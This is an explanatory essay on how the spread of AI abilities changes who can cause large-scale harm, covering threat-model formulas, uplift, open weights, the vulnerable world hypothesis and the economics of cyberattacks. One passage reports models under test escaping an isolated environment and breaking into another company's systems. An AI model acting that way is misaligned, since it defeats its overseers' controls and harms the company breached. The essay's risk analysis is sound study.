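# How the Spread of AI Abilities Changes Who Can Cause Large-Scale Harm

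## What it means for a dangerous ability to spread

Some kinds of large-scale harm are rare partly because they are hard to cause. Breaking into hundreds of companies at once, or growing a dangerous virus, takes training, money and usually several willing people. AI systems can now write software, troubleshoot laboratory work and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and anyone with access to such a system can use some of that skill. Diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few who have it first to many others. It matters to security planners because it affects their threat models, which describe who might cause a harm, why, with what abilities, against what defences, and how bad it would be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that, according to several participants at a 2025 expert roundtable, many threat models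 in biology assume that only a few well-resourced institutions have the most dangerous abilities.

In January and February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network, in more than 55 countries. The attacker's server held so much custom software that it would normally suggest a well-funded development team, but Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign to one person or a very small group with low-to-medium technical skill. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools, and got in through weak passwords and login pages open to the internet. The attacker had the reach of a team but not its depth of skill, and mostly failed against well-kept networks or when a plan needed changing halfway, then looked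 for easier victims.

### The parts of a threat model

Quantitative threat models mostly rest on a simple product. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it like this for each route to a harm:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here E[H] is the expected harm in a year, N the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split N into the number of people trying and the number of attempts each person makes. The harm that AI adds is the product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all the routes. Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected harm would rise fourfold, even if the harm from each success stayed the same.

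When several steps must all work, the chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. A hypothetical plan with five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds about 3 times in 100. If AI raises each step's chance to 80%, the plan succeeds about 33 times in 100, roughly a tenfold gain. The plan might also need a sixth step that AI doesn't help with, such as getting hold of a controlled material. If one try in a hundred gets past that step, the gain is still tenfold, but the chance of success rises only from 1 in 3,200 to about 1 in 300. If the sixth step is impossible for the person concerned, help with the other five doesn't improve their chance of success.

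The risk of large-scale harm depends on people's motives, abilities and resources, the defences they face, and how much harm they could do. AI affects ability most directly, by explaining things, writing computer code and helping when something goes wrong. It changes resources only in part, because it can replace hired labour but cannot supply a laboratory or enriched uranium. It mostly leaves motive unchanged, though *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people may be more willing to attack when a machine keeps them anonymous and at a distance from the victim.

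When a dangerous ability spreads, the number of capable attackers grows, because some people already had the motive and lacked only the skill. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that these unskilled people might gain the most, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An old defence may stop fewer attacks when attackers have better tools, but the tools do not weaken the defence itself, and defenders can use them too.

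Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of cyberattack they studied. No single factor explained the rise, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These results are tentative because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts supplied the other estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

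### Distance to harm

How much a given model matters depends on what a person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a harmful outcome as lying behind a gate, which an actor needs a ladder to get over. The rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and access. A state weapons programme, a criminal gang and a curious student each already have some of the rungs, but not the same ones. AI adds more, and what matters is whether the remaining gap closes. The height of the gate represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, so the harm behind a high gate may be less severe than the harm behind a low one.

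The same model therefore helps more in some fields than in others. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so AI can provide most of what an attacker needs. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped an isolated environment on their own and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In biology, a model can give good laboratory advice, but someone still has to obtain materials and make an experiment work by hand. AI helps least with nuclear weapons, because information alone can't produce fissile material. AI might still help a state that already has reactors and engineers.

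The picture helps sort claims but doesn't measure anything. It also doesn't show that some rungs can replace others, as when a rich group hires the skill it lacks. The gaps also change over time. The Federation of American Scientists warns against overconfidence in both directions, because a model's impressive answers may not lead to results in the lab, and today's bottlenecks may not last.

### Cost, floor, ceiling and reach

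Saying that AI "makes attacks easier" can mean any of four things. Spear phishing, or fraud by personalised email, is a convenient example because Brundage and colleagues discussed most of these meanings in connection with it. Good spear phishing used to take skilled labour, since somebody had to research each victim and write a believable message.

If AI does the research and writing, costs fall for a gang that already runs such frauds. If someone who does not speak the victim's language can now write a convincing message, the floor has dropped, meaning that less skilled people can do the harmful thing. If the gang can send tailored messages to a million people instead of a hundred, its reach has widened. Brundage and colleagues call a system "efficient" when it does a task more cheaply or quickly than a human, and "scalable" when more computing power or more copies let it do many more instances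 of the task. A system can be efficient without being scalable. If the gang can imitate a particular relative's voice on the telephone, which most people could never do, it has gained a new kind of attack. The ceiling has risen when even the most skilled attackers can do worse things than before.

Each of these changes a different factor in the product. A lower floor mainly adds people, and may raise their chance of success. Lower cost and wider reach add attempts. A higher ceiling increases the harm from a successful attempt, or opens targets that attackers couldn't hit before. In the firewall campaign, the floor dropped and the reach widened but the ceiling hardly moved, so ordinary measures such as better passwords would have stopped much of it.

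Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models would mainly lower the floor by reducing barriers for people without training, while specialised design tools, which help to engineer biological molecules, would raise the ceiling by extending what sophisticated actors could do. That division is now less clear because AI agents, which plan and use other software on their own, can operate some of the specialised tools for users who could not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes AI both lowering the floor and raising the ceiling in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). It adds that lowering the floor does not require a scientific advance, because making existing methods usable by more people is enough.

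### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Very few of these abilities are harmful in themselves. A system that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. Such an ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues remark that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, which suggests that one could remove little of it without losing the benefits too. CSIS calls an ability "dangerous" only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

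Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use, often an ordinary internet search. So a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns it. Murray and colleagues distinguish uplift in efficacy (a better chance that an attack works), in volume (more attacks) and in targets (larger or better-defended victims).

Marginal risk, a broader idea, is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives already allow. The standard treatment is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the likely attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of what the new models add, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined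 left out part of this. In their own two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, with plausible defences hard to find. Models have improved enormously at finding software flaws since the first judgement was made in February 2024, so that judgement has held up less well than the method.

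Large uplift can come with small marginal risk. A novice may become much better at planning an experiment and still be stopped by the lack of a laboratory or by a supplier who refuses the order. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that small increases in risk add up if each new model need only be acceptable compared with the last one. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%, though no single release would appear responsible.

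### How people get access

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible, because even if a website takes down its copy, nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Models could spread through theft too, including models stronger than any that a developer has chosen to release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

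| Route | What the user gets | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for vetted users | Answers, sometimes with fewer restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Public app or programming interface | Answers | Yes | Yes |
| Customisation through the developer's service | A version adapted with the user's own examples | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | A full copy to run and change | Not by default | No |
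| Stolen or leaked weights | A full copy of a model meant to stay closed | No | No |

Anterola and colleagues account for these routes by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for public access through a programming interface and below 1 for access limited to vetted users, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. The same model therefore gets a different factor depending on who can use it and what they can do to it. A closed model's restrictions are also useful only for a short time if open-weight models soon catch up, and Bengio and colleagues put that lag at under a year.

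### Two senses of concentration

Writers on AI use "concentration" for two developments that seem opposed. The first is that one person becomes able to do more, so a lone attacker can do a team's work. Since many people can get the same help, this kind of concentration grows as the ability spreads across the population. The second is that ability gathers with the few firms and states that control the strongest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes technology companies whose power is in some respects becoming comparable to that of countries, and which could cut weaker states off from models or computing power.

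Both happened at once in the firewall campaign. The attacker had a team's worth of labour, but only while the companies behind the AI services kept supplying it. Open weights would have removed that dependence for this attacker and for every legitimate user.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced models could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that centralising access for safety leaves a handful of private companies to decide who may work at the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues similarly object that the developers of closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable. They concede that open models do little to reduce concentration in the market for computing hardware.

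### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can show the direction of a change's effect and the assumptions it depends on, but not its size. The history of earlier technologies offers real outcomes, but from few cases, and tools such as printing presses and rifles, unlike AI, did none of their users' thinking. Experiments with novices measure uplift directly, but only on a chosen task and with volunteers who mean no harm. Their results also go out of date quickly. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Tests of models are quicker and easier to repeat, but scores do not reliably predict real-world risk, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Observed attacks prove that something has happened, but they over-represent careless attackers. AWS learned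 so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on a public server. Expert estimates can cover events that have no record, but in Murray and colleagues' exercise the experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over chances of success. Models of restricted access can calculate the value of a delay if their inputs are right, but those inputs are often guesses. Anterola and colleagues, for example, describe their exposure factors as illustrative.

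## The argument that rare malice matters once ability is common

Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and hardly any of them know how to kill thousands or millions. If that knowledge became common, the argument goes, even very rare malice would make a catastrophe likely. In the product N × P × h, the argument is about N, the number of attempts, which depends on how many people are both able and willing to make one.

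### Joy, Bostrom and Amodei

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the twenty-first-century technologies of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither rare materials nor large programmes: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Organisms and tiny robots could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski had the motive, patience and intelligence to do greater harm, but not the training. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote.

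The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is "easy nukes". After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and sooner or later people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Nuclear weapons are out of most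 people's reach because the material is hard to make. The energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, according to Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023).

The vulnerable world hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

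- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (The other types involve states with reasons to strike first, large numbers of people who each do a little damage, and accidents.)

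A technology that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent in a year that killed billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single group would be enough. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

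Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) connects the argument to AI as a source of skill, which was not the main subject of either earlier essay. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects the two are negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline to learn how. AI could break the correlation by raising the loner to the expert's level. Amodei worries more about a model guiding someone through weeks or months of troubleshooting, as technical support does for people who are bad with computers, than about any single fact it might give away.

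### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a population of 10 million, 1,000 people have the skill to carry out a large-scale attack, and 1 in 10 million of them would attempt it in a given year. The expected number of attempts is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0001 a year. AI then spreads the skill to 1 million people, who attempt the attack at the ordinary rate of 1 in a million a year, so the expected number of attempts rises to 1 a year. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − e^(−expected number), which here is about 63%.

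| Invented scenario | Able people | Share willing in a year | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is rare | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Skill is common | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Skill is common, but only 1 in 100 of the willing persists | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

The number of able people grew 1,000-fold, but expected attempts grew 10,000-fold because the skilled had been only one-tenth as willing as everyone else. That difference affects only the expected number of attempts before the spread. If the skilled had been as willing as other people, the expected number would have been 0.001 a year before the spread and still 1 a year after it. The correlation between ability and motive therefore matters mainly for interpreting the past. If it is real, the good behaviour of today's experts is poor evidence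 of how a much larger group would behave.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a general version of the calculation for technologies that could end a civilisation:

C(y) = (1 − p)^(E × y)

If E people or groups have the means to end civilisation, and each has a chance p of using them in any given year, civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × p) years. If ten times as many have the means, each must be ten times less likely to use them for the risk to stay the same. With a million such people or groups, p would have to be below one in a billion to keep the chance of disaster over ten years below 1%, and Sotos doubts that human nature allows so low a rate.

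E counts only people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the scale required. Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although bomb designs are comparatively well known. A chatbot that taught everyone to design a bomb would not change that number. Likewise, the increase from 1,000 to 1 million in the invented example assumes that AI, or something else, also overcomes the obstacles of materials, equipment and manual skill. Joy assumed that knowledge would be enough, and for biology that assumption is still the most doubtful part of the argument.

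The calculations also assume that people act independently. Amodei gives a reason to doubt this: mass murderers follow something like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the 1990s and 2000s, and Amodei knows of no technological change that explains the shift. If attackers copy each other, attempts will cluster, so an average of one a year could mean many quiet years followed by several attempts at once. The first well-publicised attack would raise the danger of more, and a long quiet spell would be less reassuring than the formula suggests.

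### Are skilled people less willing?

Amodei supports the negative correlation between ability and malice mostly by describing the typical expert. He also lists exceptions: Kaczynski; the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A few cases cannot settle whether experts are less willing than other people to do such harm, since nobody knows how many unskilled people would have done the same if they could.

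Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against the correlation. Amodei answers that if attacks are hard, only able people will succeed, even if less able people also want to attack. He predicts that if attacks no longer required ability, a substantial number of less able people would carry them out, as they already do with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. His answer is sound for difficult attacks but weaker for attacks with guns or simple bombs, which don't require much education. If those attackers are also well educated, something else must explain it. General education is also a poor measure of the ability in question, since a degree in engineering is very different from training in virology.

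The argument does not depend on the correlation, but it does need enough people with the motive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, arguing that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. But the record of attacks would look much the same if hardly anyone wanted to. Bostrom does offer some evidence of motive, citing Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

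AI might also change motives. Several specialists in threat assessment, who try to identify people who may be about to commit violence, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning. One reason they gave was that getting technical information from a chatbot makes people feel powerful. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. The specialists' warning rests on professional judgement, which can't show how often this happens or whether the same people would have become violent anyway. If the specialists are right, the invented example is wrong to assume that the share of people willing to cause harm stays constant as ability spreads.

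### Would they choose this method and keep going?

Amodei thinks the best objection, though he has rarely seen it raised, is that a model may be useful for an attack in principle without bad actors being much inclined to use it that way. Most individual attackers are disturbed and behave unpredictably. A biological attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It could also take months, even with AI guidance, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

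Amodei replies that this protection is too weak to depend on, because what disturbed loners want to do can change unpredictably. Ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, will put in a lot of time and effort. Advances in biology might one day make it possible to target particular groups, which would add a new motive. And a rare motive "only has to materialize once". Amodei would still bet against an attack coming as soon as one is widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

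The reply is reasonable, but its example of the hijackers doesn't address the worry about AI, which was that it would empower the far more numerous people who have no group behind them. The hijackers belonged to an organisation with money, training and a plan, so they show only that determined groups can persist. How many people without a group would persist is an empirical question, and the answer greatly affects the risk. In the invented example, if only 1 in 100 of the willing keeps going, expected attempts fall from 1 a year to 0.01, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given year falls from 63% to about 1%.

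That is much safer than 63%, though still 100 times the figure from before the skill spread, and it applies to only 10 million people. In a world of 8 billion with the same rates, the expected number would be 8 attempts a year, even after 99 in 100 would-be attackers had given up. Better AI models could also reduce the need for persistence, as they reduce the need for skill, because an AI agent could do most of the tedious work. They would have less effect on an attacker's fear of infection or wish to choose the victims.

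The number of steps remaining also affects who is likely to attack. Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, with a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain is long, the attacker is most likely to be a powerful actor, even though there are few of them, because weak actors nearly always fail at some step. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. The case for worrying about individuals therefore depends on AI removing whole steps or making them very easy.

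Some specialists think individual attackers already get too much attention. In a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson criticise a fixation on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which they argue leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Their objection is about priorities and is compatible with everything Bostrom and Amodei claim about rare malice. But it suggests that an organised group with a small gap in its skills may be a more urgent concern than a loner who lacks everything.

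### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive. He had yet to see data showing such a trend, though people in the technology world often claimed one for guns, germs, hacking and much else. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. By one index, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

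This is a good reply to the claim that destruction has been getting steadily easier, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose black ball is a sudden exception that earlier trends would not reveal. The observations also date from 2012 and 2018, before capable AI agents existed. The firewall campaign of early 2026 is the kind of case that belongs in Hanson's missing data series, although its scale is measured in break-ins rather than deaths.

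Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that capabilities that make catastrophe nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even under today's weak governance. Nielsen thinks most people in science and technology assume this without arguing for it, and that he did too for most of his life. The two sides disagree about whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to control.

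To illustrate how such a recipe could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood the chemistry, anyone could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen did not work through the chemistry in detail, and the example shows only that a recipe for ruin is conceivable, not that one exists on Earth.

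Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. A technology's danger also depends on the defences against it. Fire is less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes, and a virus is less of a threat to people who are immune to it. On this view, the world can fall anywhere between vulnerable and friendly, and defences can make it friendlier. Sotos allows for this by counting fewer people as able when defences are good.

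The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful about finding dangers in advance. He objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor because technologies grow out of one another in ways that can be studied, and he proposes mapping them as a "tech tree" so that governments can identify catastrophic technologies before anyone develops them. But a detailed map would risk spreading dangerous ideas, as Bostrom's story about Szilard illustrates. Szilard couldn't persuade colleagues to keep quiet about the chain reaction without telling them why, and his explanation spread the idea.

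### Reducing the number of willing people

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, or ten million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed for devastation could then lie anywhere across roughly four powers of ten. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between half the residual's original size and its full original size. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5% of the four.

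This result depends on Bostrom's question, though, which is whether civilisation falls once a black ball has appeared. If the question is instead how likely an attack is in a given year, halving the number of willing people can help a great deal. In the invented example, it would cut the chance from 63% to 39% when one attempt is expected a year, and from about 1% to 0.5% when 0.01 attempts are expected. With ten expected attempts a year, the chance would still be over 99%. Reducing the residual is therefore most useful while attempts are still rare.

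Ćirković argues that policy can change how many people belong to the residual. He mainly suggests that totalitarian rule and ideology create many of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković wants governments to limit totalitarian movements and to deradicalise people where they can. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim about terrorism, as he partly acknowledges by calling for more research. But the character is a highly skilled person whose experiences made her willing to cause mass harm, and Amodei's typical expert could change in the same way.

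### What surveillance and global governance would cost

If the residual will never reach zero, the remaining option is to stop its members before they act. This can be fairly easy while few people have the skill, and Bostrom suggests screening applicants to certain laboratories during the early years of a dangerous technology. The burden grows as the skill spreads. Suppose a screening test wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless people. It would flag about one innocent person among the 1,000 skilled people of the invented example, but about 1,000 among the million able people, to find one real attacker.

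For the hardest cases, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings live, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its output. The system would also need strong global governance, because a pandemic could begin in any country that refused to join. Since it might take many years to build, while a new danger could appear within days, Bostrom thinks the world might need to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody could misuse the system once it existed.

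Bostrom also concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conformist, and that a bad world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and he says little about the downsides because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson objects that someone looking for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new dangers, and warns against designing policy around extreme and unlikely cases. Amodei, who fears large actors seizing power even more than small ones causing destruction, prefers narrower measures such as safeguards on models, transparency laws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom supports narrow measures too, including background checks and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers, but warns that they would cover only some of the possible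 black balls.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, and has done surprisingly little harm with it. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees of both people's freedoms and the power to stop catastrophes, but he does not claim to know how to build it.

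Surveillance could also increase the threat it is meant to reduce. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance radicalises more people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. If a monitoring system stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people willing to make one, the same number would get through as before.

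## Theories of cheap attacks and of the contest between attack and defence

Most criminals who attack computers want money, so they choose victims who are worth the effort. AI can reduce that effort. The resulting harm depends on how many more victims become worth attacking and on whether defenders, who can also use AI, improve as quickly.

### The 2018 forecasts

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that, unless defences improved, AI would change threats in three ways. First, existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out a given attack, they could do it more often, and more targets would be worth attacking. Second, new threats would appear. Some would involve tasks that no human team could do, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and others would exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. If a single AI system controlled a fleet of robots, for example,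 one attack on it could make them all fail at once. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

The forecast that existing threats would expand has been the most accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI very likely contributed to a recent rise in phishing, and that in cyberattacks it has so far mostly made existing methods faster or increased their scale. It adds that better detection could explain part of the recorded increase in attacks. Some new threats have also appeared, such as fraudsters using AI-generated video to get past identity checks.

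Automated hacking took longer than Brundage and colleagues' horizon of about five years. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe the commonly used language models of 2023 as having limited hacking skill. Some AI agents matched junior professional testers in 2025, and the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came in July 2026. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

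### Why most people escape most attacks

In 2010 nearly two billion people used the internet, often without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) attributes this to the cost of attacks. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Once a criminal has the equipment, sending 10 million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on a talk by Herley. A targeted attack requires work for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people.

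A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Few people are worth that much. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. The attacker ignores nearly everyone else, including people with terrible security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose dog's name would unlock the account. A criminal could sometimes profit from knowing the name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

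AI weakens this protection because a language model can do the research on each victim. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose there are 100 targets worth $1 million each, 10,000 worth $20,000 and 1 million worth $500, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The most an attacker could sensibly spend on an attempt is then $100,000 in the first group, $2,000 in the second and $50 in the third.

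| Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Targets worth attacking | Expected successes | Expected takings before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 | $10 million |
| $100 | 10% | 10,100 | 1,010 | $30 million |
| $10 | 10% | 1,010,100 | 101,010 | $80 million |
| $10 | 1% | 10,100 | 101 | $3 million |
| $1 | 1% | 1,010,100 | 10,101 | $8 million |

When the cost of an attack falls from $5,000 to $10, the number of victims rises 10,000-fold but the criminals' takings rise only eightfold, because the new victims have much less to steal. The richest targets were already worth attacking. Cheaper attacks endanger people who used to be safe because attacking them would have cost more than it brought in.

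Defence can have an equally large effect. If an attack costs $10, cutting its chance of success from 10% to 1% reduces the number of victims about 1,000-fold, because the million poorest targets are no longer worth attacking. But if the cost of an attack then falls to $1, they are worth attacking again.

The example leaves out the cost of preparing an attack. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues include it in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), which defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. If that preparation costs $100,000 and each victim yields $10, an attacker needs more than 10,000 victims to make a profit. This is why criminals have mostly ignored obscure programs with a handful of users. AI could make such programs worth attacking by lowering the cost of preparation.

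AI could also raise the profit from each victim. Criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because studying every victim's files took too long. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI agents to read through a victim's documents and images after a break-in and work out what is most valuable. AI makes it less necessary for attackers to choose between crude attacks on many people and tailored attacks on a few.

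All this concerns attackers who want a profit. Losing money will not deter someone who wants to kill people or cause chaos, although a limited budget still restricts what they can try. Lower costs matter to them mainly by making an attack affordable.

### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given what each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance can change as spending grows, even if the two sides always spend equal amounts. In many contests, they argue, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Some writers instead treat the balance as a fixed ratio, in which an attacker must always spend, for example, three times as much as the defender to win.

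They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because an invader can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

Their model of cyberattacks follows the same logic. A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random, the expected number of zero days is

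E[S] = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw. The number peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. It rises at first because two sides that each find few flaws mostly find different ones, and it falls later because the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Better AI tools for finding flaws act like extra effort by both sides, so on this model they would increase the number of zero days before reducing it.

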